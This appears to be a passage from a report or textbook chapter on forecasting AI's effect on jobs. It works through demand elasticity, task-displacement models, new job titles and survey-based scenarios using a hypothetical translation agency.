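**Who pays.** A company that has to translate its safety warnings by law will order about the same number of words at any price, so its elasticity is close to 0. A city office that spends a fixed translation budget every year has an elasticity of exactly 1, because a price cut of a third buys it half as many words again. Suppose the agency divides its expected orders into three groups:

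| Clients | Elasticity | Words at today's price | Words after a 36% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations required by law | 0.2 | 15 million | 16.4 million |
| Offices with a fixed budget | 1 | 9 million | 14.1 million |
| Firms with much untranslated material | 2.5 | 6 million | 18.3 million |
| All clients | | 30 million | 48.8 million |

The agency needs 54 translators for these orders. Using the average elasticity of 0.9, weighted by today's orders, would give only 49. That average is too low because the clients who respond most to price make up a growing share of the business as the price falls.

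Most forecasters don't have such data for hundreds of occupations. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, used the company's GPT-5.4 model to estimate how much more of each occupation's output people would buy within two to three years if its price fell 10 percent. The estimated response was among the smallest for firefighters and home health aides and among the largest for software developers and graphic designers. Richmond combined these estimates with each occupation's AI exposure and need for a human worker, and classed 12 percent of US jobs as likely to grow with AI and 18 percent as at high risk of automation.

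Such estimates come from a language model's general knowledge of the economy, and Richmond calls them rough indicators. Richmond also describes them as largely consistent with published research, but they put the elasticity for teachers at 0.3 to 0.45, while Angerhofer and colleagues found 0.72 in Wisconsin. The estimates are more useful for ranking occupations than as inputs to the formula.

### How the estimate goes wrong

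An elasticity measured at today's price may not hold at a lower one. If the values people place on different uses follow an exponential distribution, one of several Bessen considers, the elasticity is proportional to the price. The agency's elasticity might be 1.5 today, but after a 36 percent price cut it would be 0.96. Orders would grow by 72 percent, compared with 95 percent if the elasticity stayed at 1.5. The agency would need 57 translators, three fewer than the fixed-ratio forecast, whereas a constant elasticity would put the number four above that forecast.

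Firms may also keep the savings. Oks puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents by cash machine and $1.07 by teller, and notes that a bank could lower its fees or keep the difference as profit. How much a translation agency passes on depends on its competitors. If every rival has the same software, clients will soon ask for a discount, but an agency with the only certified translators for a rare language can keep its price. Firms may therefore pass on little in the first year and more as rivals catch up, so an early drop in jobs could partly reverse.

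Quality changes as well. If software lets the agency deliver in a day instead of a week, some clients will order more at the same price. A forecaster who attributes all the extra orders to a price cut made at the same time will overestimate the elasticity. Bessen avoided part of the problem by counting vehicles without adjusting for quality, although a 2007 car is a very different product from a 1910 one.

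The formula also assumes that people still do the rest of the work. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases its consumption, raises demand for an occupation only if buyers respond strongly to cheaper output and technology can't easily replace the workers. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI workers compete with people for openings. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4, and by 0.3 points at 8. AI does about a third of the work in every case, but when firms can grow, it fills new positions instead of replacing existing staff. The exact figures depend on how the simulated firms hire and fire. Still, an elasticity of 1.5 would add translators at the agency, where software only speeds people up, but is far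 too low to protect workers in the simulation, where AI competes for their jobs.

### Very large price falls

Critics of this method can point out that past elasticities are a poor guide to demand when a price falls by 90 percent. For example, an economist in 1810 who knew that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth was 2.13, and assumed it would stay constant, would have forecast that each American would eventually buy more than a million times as much.

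The same error could affect the agency. If software made 90 percent of the work ten times faster, the time per word would fall to 0.19 and the price by 65 percent. The agency would need 55 translators with a constant elasticity of 1.5, but only 30 if the elasticity fell in proportion to the price. If software took over all the work, the agency would need none at any elasticity, because the price could not fall below the 20 percent that pays for other things. Richmond accepts that AI could cut costs so far that demand can't keep up.

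Bessen replies that elasticities change slowly, so those of the recent past should hold for ten or twenty years if AI serves the same markets that computers have served. He adds that machines rarely take over a whole occupation. He found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had largely disappeared by 2010 because of automation.

That reply was stronger in 2019, when AI failed at many ordinary tasks. In Bessen's model, the elasticity depends on price, not time, and AI could lower prices much faster than the power loom did. The price of cotton cloth fell by an average of about 3.4 percent a year over two centuries. At that rate, a 36 percent fall takes about 13 years. The agency could cut its price that much within a year of buying the software.

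The reply holds where people still do much of the work, because their pay keeps the price from falling very far. If the price falls by about a third, the agency can learn something from how its clients responded to past discounts. If it falls by two thirds, the agency should assume that the elasticity shrinks as the price drops. It should also look for potential clients who now translate nothing, because past orders contain no information about them.

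## Counting the tasks machines take over and the new ones people gain

So far the translation agency's figures have treated its software as something that makes translators faster. The software also writes first drafts, which translators used to do, and makes mistakes that translators now have to find. A productivity ratio combines the lost task and the new one in a single number. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, built a model that counts them separately.

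### From a list of tasks to the labor share

Making a shirt involves designing it, spinning yarn, weaving, sewing, keeping accounts and selling it, and either people or machines can do each task. In the model, tasks run from N − 1 to N, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines. The newest task, N, suits people best. Machines, including software, do every task up to a threshold, I, and people do the rest. The range always has length 1, so when a new task appears at the top, the oldest one drops out at the bottom.

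Automation raises I, and inventing new tasks for people raises N. Both change the task content of production, Γ (gamma), which is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. In the simplest version of the model, Γ = N − I. If tasks run from 0 to 1 (N = 1) and machines do those up to 0.3 (I = 0.3), Γ is 0.7. If machines then learn the tasks up to 0.45, Γ falls to 0.55. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, Γ recovers to 0.65.

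An industry's labor share is the part of its value added (its sales minus the materials and services it buys) that goes to workers' pay. In the model it depends on Γ and on the relative cost of people and machines:

labor share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ))

Here w is the cost of a given amount of work done by people, r is the cost of the same amount done by machines, and σ (sigma) measures how easily employers can replace one kind of task with another when prices change. If σ is 1, prices have no effect and the labor share equals Γ. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8, so prices matter only a little. Suppose Γ is 0.6 and people and machines cost the same, so the labor share is 60 percent. If w rises by 10 percent, the labor share rises to 60.5 percent. If instead machines take over another tenth of all tasks, it falls to 50 percent.

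Automation always lowers an industry's labor share in this model, whatever the value of σ, because a smaller Γ always makes the fraction smaller. It doesn't always lower the industry's demand for labor, because

wage bill = value added × labor share

The wage bill is everything employers pay their workers. When Γ falls from 0.7 to 0.55 in the simplest version, the wage bill shrinks unless value added grows by more than 27 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the fall in the labor share the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the other direction, because cheaper production raises output, which increases demand for people in the tasks machines don't do. New tasks also have a productivity effect, and they raise the labor share. This increase is the reinstatement effect. In the model, new tasks therefore always increase labor demand.

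### Why a mediocre machine can cost more jobs than a brilliant one

The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. Suppose a furniture factory spends $80 per chair on pay and $20 on everything else. A machine takes over tasks that cost $20 per chair in pay. One model of the machine costs $19 per chair to run and another costs $2. The factory passes the whole saving on to customers, and the elasticity of demand for its chairs is 2.

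| | Cost per chair | Chairs sold | Wage bill | Chairs per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $100 | 100 | $8,000 | as before |
| Machine costing $19 a chair | $99 | 102 | about $6,120 | up by a third |
| Machine costing $2 a chair | $82 | 149 | about $8,920 | up by a third |

If wages don't change, the expensive machine reduces jobs by 23 percent and the cheap one increases them by 12 percent. Both machines raise output per worker by exactly a third, so a forecaster who knew only the productivity ratio would predict the same number of jobs in both cases.

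Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace people but are barely better or cheaper than the workers. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced many human agents but which most people consider poor. The same machine saves more where workers are scarce and expensive. This may be why automation seems to have been better for labor demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are aging quickly, than in the United States.

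Some technologies raise output per worker without moving any tasks between people and machines. A better sewing machine makes its user faster, and a faster robot that replaces an older one lowers costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect technologies like these to raise labor demand in nearly all realistic cases. For an AI forecast, this means workers may benefit in a year when software gets cheaper at tasks it already does, but may not in a year when it becomes able to do new ones.

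When automation shrinks one industry's wage bill, people and spending may move to industries that use more labor. This composition effect was large when American farms mechanized. Labor's share of value added in agriculture fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870, when farming was a third of the economy. But production shifted toward manufacturing, where labor's share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. Total labor demand rose, partly because factories created new jobs for machinists, engineers and clerks.

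### The agency's new task

Checking machine drafts raises the time per word from 0.55 to 0.65 of the old time, so the agency needs 39 translators instead of 33 for 30 million words. It also raises the price from 0.64 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.72 of the old price. At an elasticity of demand of 1, the agency needs 39 / 0.72, or about 54 translators.

| Elasticity | Translators without the checking | Translators with the checking |
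|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 39 |
| 1 | 52 | 54 |
| 1.5 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 81 | 75 |

As the model predicts, the agency's labor share fell from 80 to 69 percent when the software took over most of the drafting, and the new checking task raises it to 72 percent. But checking reduces the number of jobs if the elasticity of demand is above about 1.4, because it makes translations more expensive and clients order fewer of them.

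The new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model make production more valuable or cheaper, whereas this task only corrects the software's mistakes. If clients instead wanted a translator to vouch for every text, and paid for this on top of the lower price without ordering fewer words, the agency would need 61 translators at an elasticity of 1. A forecaster who finds a new task therefore has to ask whether customers would miss it.

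### What happened to US labor demand

To measure these effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo used official data on pay, value added and capital in US industries. They combined the data into 43 industries for 1947–87 and used 61 for 1987–2017. They measured labor demand by the private sector's wage bill per capita and divided its growth into four parts.

The productivity effect is the growth of GDP per person. The composition effect measures shifts between industries with high and low labor shares. The substitution effect is the change in each industry's labor share that the formula predicts from wages and the cost of capital, with σ at 0.8. The rest of the change in an industry's labor share counts as a change in task content. Acemoglu and Restrepo averaged this remainder over five years for each industry, then added up the negative averages to get the displacement effect and the positive ones to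 get the reinstatement effect.

| Percent a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

*The composition and substitution effects were small in both periods.*

In the first four decades after World War II, machines took over a lot of work, but new tasks for people made up for almost all of it. After 1987, machines took over tasks faster and new tasks appeared more slowly. The gap reduced labor demand by about 10 percent over the next thirty years. In manufacturing, the tasks lost to machines reduced labor demand by about 30 percent, not counting the effect of new tasks.

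A forecaster in 1987 who extended the earlier trend would have expected the wage bill per person to double by 2017, but it grew by about half. Most of the error would have come from productivity growth, which slowed by 0.86 percentage points a year, while the change in task content accounts for about 0.34 points a year. The two may be connected, since new tasks raise productivity. But even a forecaster who knew the later productivity figures would have been too optimistic if they had assumed that new tasks would keep pace with automation, as they had for the previous forty years.

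Labor's share of national income has also fallen. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that the US share has dropped by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth, since the early 2000s, the steepest decline among the industrial countries where it has fallen. They argue that such a large fall is hard to explain with the standard model, in which employers gradually replace workers with machines as prices change, but can be explained by machines taking over whole tasks.

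### How far to trust the decomposition

Displacement and reinstatement are inferred from the changes in labor shares that remain after adjusting for prices, rather than observed directly, so any mistake in that adjustment affects both estimates. Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar results with other values of σ and other rates of technical progress. They also calculated that, without any change in tasks, explaining the labor shares would have required workers or machines to become more productive by several times the productivity growth that the US economy actually had.

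The estimate of the net change is more reliable than the split between the two effects, because the split assumes that an industry doesn't automate and create new tasks within the same five years. The translation agency did both at once, so an economist who applied the method to its accounts would record the whole fall in its labor share, from 80 to 72 percent, as displacement and find no reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this limitation and describe both estimates as lower bounds.

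Market power could also explain part of the fall in labor shares. If the agency raised its price by 10 percent without changing anything else, pay would fall from 80 to 73 percent of the price, and the method would again show displacement, although no software was involved. The same would happen if employers gained more power to hold wages below what workers add to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume competitive markets and leave these possibilities to later work.

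Trade in finished goods is less of a problem. If Americans buy Chinese chairs instead of American ones, the US furniture industry shrinks, but the mix of tasks in the remaining factories need not change. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that changes in task content were unrelated to imports of finished goods from China but were related to offshoring. A firm that sends its sewing abroad loses labor-intensive tasks, just as it would if a machine took them over.

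The best evidence for the method is that its estimates agree with separate measures of technology. Task content moved against labor in industries with more robots, with more routine jobs in 1990 and, within manufacturing, with more firms using automated equipment. It moved toward labor in industries with more new job titles and new occupations. These correlations make it likely that the estimates capture automation and new tasks, but they don't confirm how large either effect was.

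The same fall in the wage bill can also leave different numbers of people employed. If the agency's wage bill fell by a tenth, it could employ 45 translators at the old pay or 50 at a tenth less. Acemoglu and Restrepo don't model the split between job losses and pay cuts, which depends on how readily people leave when pay falls. Their figures therefore can't directly replace the agency's productivity ratio.

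### Counting new job titles

A more direct way to measure new tasks is to look for jobs that didn't exist before. Lin (2011) did this in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* by comparing successive editions of official occupation lists. Lin found that people were more likely to do new kinds of work in cities that started out with many college graduates and a wide variety of industries. Using Lin's data, Acemoglu and Restrepo found in earlier work that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. An occupation can grow mainly in its old titles, so new kinds of work may account for less than half of that growth.

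*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to eight decades. The Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words, and its staff sort the answers into occupations using an index of about 35,000 titles. When a title that matches nothing in the index keeps coming up, managers decide whether to add it. "Airplane designer" appeared in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of US workers in 2018 held jobs with titles added since 1940.

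To find out where the new titles came from, they compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with the tasks that workers in each occupation perform and with the job titles, which describe what workers provide. A patent that resembles the tasks probably describes a machine that could replace the workers. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matches the work of mail handlers. A patent that resembles the job titles probably describes an invention that lets workers offer something more or better, such as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, which matches the title of nail technician.

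Autor and colleagues call the two kinds automation and augmentation. Many occupations are highly exposed to both, but only augmentation predicted new job titles. To separate cause from effect, they used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier. They found that 10 percent more exposure to augmentation raised an occupation's employment growth by about 0.36 percent over a decade, while the same increase in exposure to automation lowered it by about 0.42 percent. The harm from automation seems to have grown since 1980 while the benefit of augmentation has not, which agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's decomposition. Autor and colleagues caution that their patent measures are too imprecise to settle that comparison.

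Demand also affects where new work appears. New job titles appeared more slowly in occupations exposed to competition from Chinese imports, even after accounting for the jobs those occupations lost. They appeared faster in occupations whose services were in greater demand because the population was aging or changing. This demand helps explain the new kinds of work in personal care and cleaning, which inventions have hardly affected.

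The 60 percent figure is probably too high. The index doesn't record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if a tenth of an occupation's titles were new, a tenth of its workers held them. In their 2026 paper, they counted workers with new titles directly, using the job descriptions people had written in a large census survey. They found that 18.3 percent of workers between 2011 and 2023 held titles introduced since 1970, while the older method would have given about a third.

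The 2026 paper also shows that new work goes disproportionately to younger and more educated people, even within the same occupation, and pays a little more. The extra pay is about 5 percent for job titles introduced between 2000 and 2018, under 2 percent for those from 1980 to 2000, and nothing for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues interpret this as scarce skills losing value once more people learn them, though another possible explanation is that recent titles paid better from the start.

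For a forecaster, the kind of new work matters as much as the amount. Before 1980, many new job titles appeared in middle-paid factory and office work. Since then, they have appeared mostly in professional jobs and, for people without a degree, in low-paid services. A typist whose work disappeared in 1990 may have been qualified for few of the many new tasks in the economy. National figures for displacement and reinstatement can therefore nearly balance even when one occupation has all the losses and another gets the new tasks.

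### Whether people will get the new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people are better than machines at the newest tasks. That was a reasonable assumption about the machines of 1950, which had to be built for each purpose. It is less obvious for AI systems, which can attempt a new office task as soon as someone describes it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what happens if the assumption fails completely. In Restrepo's model, computers can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. In the long run computers do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work may still be done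 only by people.

People would still earn wages, but no more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. If $4 of computing could do an hour of a translator's work, nobody would pay a translator more than $4 an hour. The economy could grow a hundredfold without changing that limit, so labor's share of income would fall toward zero.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before, because workers could always set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to. The argument depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy, the separate economy might not be able to afford them. Even if the argument holds, it applies only to the total wages of all workers, so wages in a particular occupation could still fall.

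How quickly the limit on wages would apply depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, machines take over a worker's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least computing, and wages change smoothly, with temporary declines. If computing power is plentiful but no one has found a method for automating a task, that task can go from impossible to automated at once. When the last task in an occupation is automated, the wage drops suddenly to the cost of the computing, and a forecast that extended the earlier trend would miss the drop.

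Critics have mostly disputed Restrepo's premises. One reply, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), considers an economy in which at least one essential physical task can never be automated. It shows that, under a common formula for production, labor's share of income then settles at the weight the formula gives to physical work. If that weight were 0.3, workers would keep 30 percent of income.

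Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, note that people watch sports because other people are competing, so a machine can't take over that work. They also doubt that workers would gain during the shift from today's partial automation to full automation, since wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They expect the transition to be slow because AI may cost more than people for a long time. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

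That estimate covers tasks such as visual inspection, where a company has to install and adapt a system. It is less useful for translation, where the software already costs little compared with a translator's pay.

Checking is where several writers expect people to keep a role. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues against Restrepo that growth will depend on how fast people can verify what AI produces, and that people will move into directing AI, checking its work and taking legal responsibility for it. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, turns a similar idea into a measure. Execution means producing a first version, such as a draft or an estimate, and evaluation means judging whether it is good enough. In Gan's model, the human labor needed for each unit of an occupation's output is

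human labor = e × s + (1 − e) × r

where e is the share of execution tasks, s is the human labor each of them still needs, and r is the human labor that each evaluation task needs however good AI gets. Suppose s is 1 and r is 0.5. If AI then cuts s by 10 percent, an occupation with 60 percent execution tasks needs 7.5 percent less labor, and one with 40 percent needs 5.7 percent less.

Gan had a language model score all 19,265 task descriptions in the O*NET database and compared a sample of the scores with those of four people. The model's scores agreed with the average of the four better than any one of them agreed with the other three. White-collar occupations with a larger share of execution tasks have grown more slowly in every period since 2012. Occupations whose execution share was 10 percentage points higher grew about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly.

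This pattern began long before 2022 and Gan found no break afterward, so it is not evidence that AI caused the difference. Most of the difference is also between broad families of occupations, such as managers and office staff. Gan assumes a value for r, the part of evaluation that people keep, and justifies it by pointing to certification, legal liability and the need for someone to take responsibility for a decision. These reasons apply much more to translating court documents than to translating product manuals.

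The agency should therefore not treat its new task as permanent. If software could do half the checking of machine drafts, each word would take 60% of the old time, and the agency would need 36 translators for 30 million words. If software could do all the checking, the agency would be back to 33.

There may also be too few people to do the checking. In one of Gan's examples, machines can check a fifth of all output and staff can cover half of the rest, so 60 percent gets checked. If AI then doubles the output, the checked share falls to 40 percent. An employer can respond by hiring more checkers, letting mistakes through or automating the checks, and only hiring raises labor demand.

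Translators also learn to spot mistakes partly by drafting. If the agency stops hiring juniors because software does the drafting, it will have fewer experienced checkers once the present ones retire. Gan calls this the evaluator pipeline and notes that nobody can test it yet, because the affected juniors haven't had time to become seniors. In an illustrative scenario, once the shortage of trained juniors first reaches senior ranks, half of the eventual decline in senior staff takes about two decades. A five-year forecast would therefore include the savings from hiring fewer juniors but miss the later shortage of experienced checkers.

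### Why new tasks are the hardest part to forecast

A forecaster can list the tasks in an occupation today and test whether software can do them, but can't list tasks that nobody does yet. The census index doesn't help, because the Census Bureau adds a title only after enough people hold it. Artificial intelligence specialists had been at work for years before their title appeared in 2000. The 2026 count of new work includes no titles introduced after 2018, so it misses every job that began with modern chatbots. The Bureau also rarely removes old titles, so the index can't show which kinds of work have died out.

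Past averages are a poor substitute for estimating new tasks in each occupation. At the rates in Acemoglu and Restrepo's decomposition, 0.35 to 0.47 percent a year, new tasks would raise labor demand by about 2 percent in five years, or one translator in an agency of 50. Checking machine drafts adds work for six translators there if output stays fixed, but it might add none at an agency whose clients do their own checking. The averages spread a few large changes over the whole economy, while a forecaster needs to know which occupations those changes will affect.

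The rate at which new tasks appear isn't fixed either. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that new tasks became rarer after 1987 partly because the US tax system favors buying equipment over hiring people, large technology companies have concentrated on automation, and government has cut back its support for long-term research. A change in tax law or in what AI companies choose to build could therefore alter the number of new tasks, and employment data from before the change would not show it.

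## Turning the estimates into a range of forecasts

Nobody can know in advance how much AI will speed up translators, how many more words their clients will order, or which new tasks will appear. But a forecaster can usually choose plausible low and high values for each and work out what every combination implies. The revised procedure has six steps.

1. Define the occupation and the horizon. The agency wants to know how many people it will need in five years to produce and check translations, whatever their job title is by then.
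2. Set expected output at today's price, which for the agency is 30 million words.
3. Choose low and high values for the time each unit of work will take, the elasticity of demand, and the time that new tasks will add.
4. Calculate the number of workers for each combination.
5. Give each combination a probability.
6. Write down now which observations would change the values or the probabilities.

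### The agency's four forecasts

The agency can do the calculation with one formula:

workers = 60 × t × P⁻ᵉ, where P = 1 − 0.8 × (1 − t)

Here t is the time per word relative to today, e is the elasticity, and P is the price relative to today. The 60 is the number of translators that 30 million words would need at today's speed, and the 0.8 is the share of the price that pays translators. The formula assumes that the software is free and that clients get the whole saving.

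The managers choose two values for t: 0.55, its value if software makes drafting four times faster, and 0.19, its value if software makes nine tenths of the work ten times faster. They choose 0.5 and 1.5 for e.

| Time per word | Price | Translators, elasticity 0.5 | Translators, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.64 | 41 | 64 |
| 0.19 | 0.35 | 19 | 55 |

The agency has 50 translators today. The fixed-ratio forecast was 60 and the trend forecast was 54, so under either one the agency should hire. It should also hire in two of the four combinations, but in the other two it should shrink, in one case to fewer than 25 translators.

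Elasticity accounts for more of the spread. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 23 translators when t is 0.55 and 35 when t is 0.19. Faster software removes 22 translators at the low elasticity but about 10 at the high one, because the lower price brings in more orders. The agency would therefore learn more from studying its clients than from studying AI, although most published research is about AI.

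That ranking depends on the ranges the managers chose. If they had already learned from discounts that the elasticity lies between 0.9 and 1.1, varying the elasticity within that range would change the forecast by only five to seven translators, while varying the time per word would change it by 18 to 20.

The forecasts also depend on the shape of the demand curve. If the elasticity shrinks in proportion to the price, the four forecasts become 40, 57, 16 and 30, all below the fixed-ratio figure of 60. Errors in expected orders are simpler to handle, since 10% fewer words at today's price means 10% fewer translators in every cell.

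Checking machine drafts adds a tenth of the time each word used to take. This raises three of the forecasts, from 41 to 46, from 19 to 26 and from 55 to 61, while the highest stays at 64. Checking protects the most jobs in the lowest forecast, where software would otherwise remove the most.

The managers shouldn't treat all these combinations as equally likely. If the time per word is 0.19 plus 0.1 for checking, translators would spend a third of their day correcting the software's mistakes, but software good enough to speed up nine tenths of the work probably makes few mistakes. The managers therefore need to estimate the probability of fast software and a heavy checking load occurring together, instead of multiplying their separate probabilities.

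The last step is to check the forecast against new data. In a randomized price test, clients who get a 5 percent discount should order about 8 percent more than clients who pay full price if the elasticity is 1.5, and less than 3 percent more if it is 0.5. The agency can also time a sample of jobs every quarter and record the hours that translators spend on corrections. Managers will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result if they decide now what each result would mean.

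### Letting the inputs change year by year

A forecast for the fifth year doesn't show how labor demand changes in the years before it. Suppose the agency's translators use the software for a fifth of the suitable work in the first year and another fifth each year after that, while orders at today's price grow steadily to 30 million words.

| Year | Time per word | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 1.5, price falls a year late |
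|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 49 | 53 | 47 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 48 | 56 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 46 | 59 | 51 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 44 | 62 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 41 | 64 | 55 |

In the last column, the agency keeps each year's saving for twelve months before lowering its price. It needs three fewer people after one year, then needs to hire again. A manager who saw only the first year would conclude that clients don't respond to price and might lay off translators the agency would soon want back. With an elasticity of 0.5, the staff also shrinks in the first year but then keeps shrinking.

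Readers of the official projections can't make this kind of check, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment only for the base year and the final year. Lee recommends forecasting intermediate outcomes such as adoption alongside employment, since forecasters can score and correct those forecasts long before the final result is known.

### Where the probabilities can come from

The agency's managers know their clients but not how fast AI will improve. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public how fast they expected it to improve. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

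Respondents gave the probability that each of three descriptions would best fit AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The economists' average probabilities were 39 percent for slow progress, 47 percent for moderate and 14 percent for rapid.

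The agency can use these numbers if it decides what each description means for its own work. Suppose slow progress means translators use the software for a third of the suitable work, which gives a time per word of 0.85. Suppose also that moderate and rapid progress give the two earlier values.

| AI progress | Probability | Time per word | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 0.85 | 54 | 62 |
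| Moderate | 47% | 0.55 | 41 | 64 |
| Rapid | 14% | 0.19 | 19 | 55 |

If the two elasticities are equally likely, the average is 53 translators, and the agency has about a 31 percent chance of needing fewer than today's 50. The average is close to the trend forecast, but a manager who sees only the average won't know about the chance of needing fewer translators.

Doubling the probability of rapid progress, at the expense of slow progress, lowers the average only to 50. Knowing the elasticity would change the average much more, to 43 if the elasticity is 0.5 and to 62 if it is 1.5. Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern among economists, whose disagreement about long-run outcomes came more from different views of what capable AI would do to the economy than from different views of how fast AI will improve. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that experts differ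 mainly about AI itself.

The economists may not be representative of their profession. Most of those invited did not take part, and those who did were younger and more often European than the original list. Karger and colleagues found that weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. They also asked which of 43 groups of occupations would grow by 2030, and found no relationship between the economists' answers and AI exposure scores. The test was weak because each person ranked only ten groups, but the result is still a reason not to turn exposure scores directly into probabilities.

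#### Forecasters' record on AI

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94 percent by September.

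Forecasts have been more accurate over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Forecasts for three other tests were also fairly close, but the forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. So the agency can put some trust in a one-year forecast of AI abilities, but over five years it should probably assign rapid progress a probability above 14 percent.

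It shouldn't raise its forecast of job losses by the same amount. Todd and most other forecasters had also expected AI to have no large effect on employment by now, and Todd thinks they have been right so far. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about what AI will be able to do and still be roughly right about jobs, at least for a while.

#### A forecasting panel for jobs

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and have them scored, people forecast employment directly. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines their forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. In the figures for December 5, 2026, forecasters gave the outcome a 50 percent chance of falling between the low and high values below.

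| Change in US employment, 2025–35 | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | −11.3% | −2.2% | +4.5% |
| All workers, if AI progress stalls | −5.2% | +0.7% | +6.0% |
| Software developers | −31.8% | −10.4% | +4.9% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −19.0% | −5.2% | +7.8% |
| Registered nurses | +1.4% | +11.8% | +28.7% |

BLS's projection of 3.5 percent growth in all jobs is near the top of the range for all workers. About 60 people had answered that question, and they disagree about timing as well as size. In Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, an account of the first round, Ľuboš Saloky expects about 11 percent fewer jobs by 2035. Patrick Molgaard, who like Saloky is one of the five professional forecasters whom Metaculus asks to explain their reasoning, expects institutions to adapt more slowly than the technology would allow. Metaculus acknowledges that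 these questions run longer than its usual ones, so its good record on those may not carry over.

The gap of about three points between the median for all workers and the median for a stall in AI progress can't simply be read as the effect of further AI progress, because whatever causes a stall might also destroy jobs in other ways. The cause might be a war that cuts off the supply of chips, for example, or a financial crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains the general problem with an election. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already bad, a bad economy will tend to follow an opposition victory even though the victory didn't cause it. The agency's managers risk the same error when they forecast staff "if we buy the software", since they are most likely to buy it in a year when they can't find translators.

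#### Language models as forecasters

A forecaster could also ask a language model for predictions. Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, gave three language models past figures for online job advertisements in 55 sectors and asked them to predict the figures for 2024 and 2025. They compared the results with a naive model that predicts the average of the last three observations. On yearly figures, the best language model had an average squared error of 656, against 1,525 for the naive model. On quarterly figures, the naive model did better, with an error of 526 against 1,206 for the best language model.

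The results depended heavily on the prompt. Telling the models to answer as a human resources manager worked better than telling them to answer as a policy researcher, and asking for growth multipliers sometimes produced absurdly large numbers. The models were GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1, which are long out of date. Job advertisements also measure hiring plans rather than employment.

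Newer AI systems are much better at forecasting in general. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July AI systems caught up with skilled people on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

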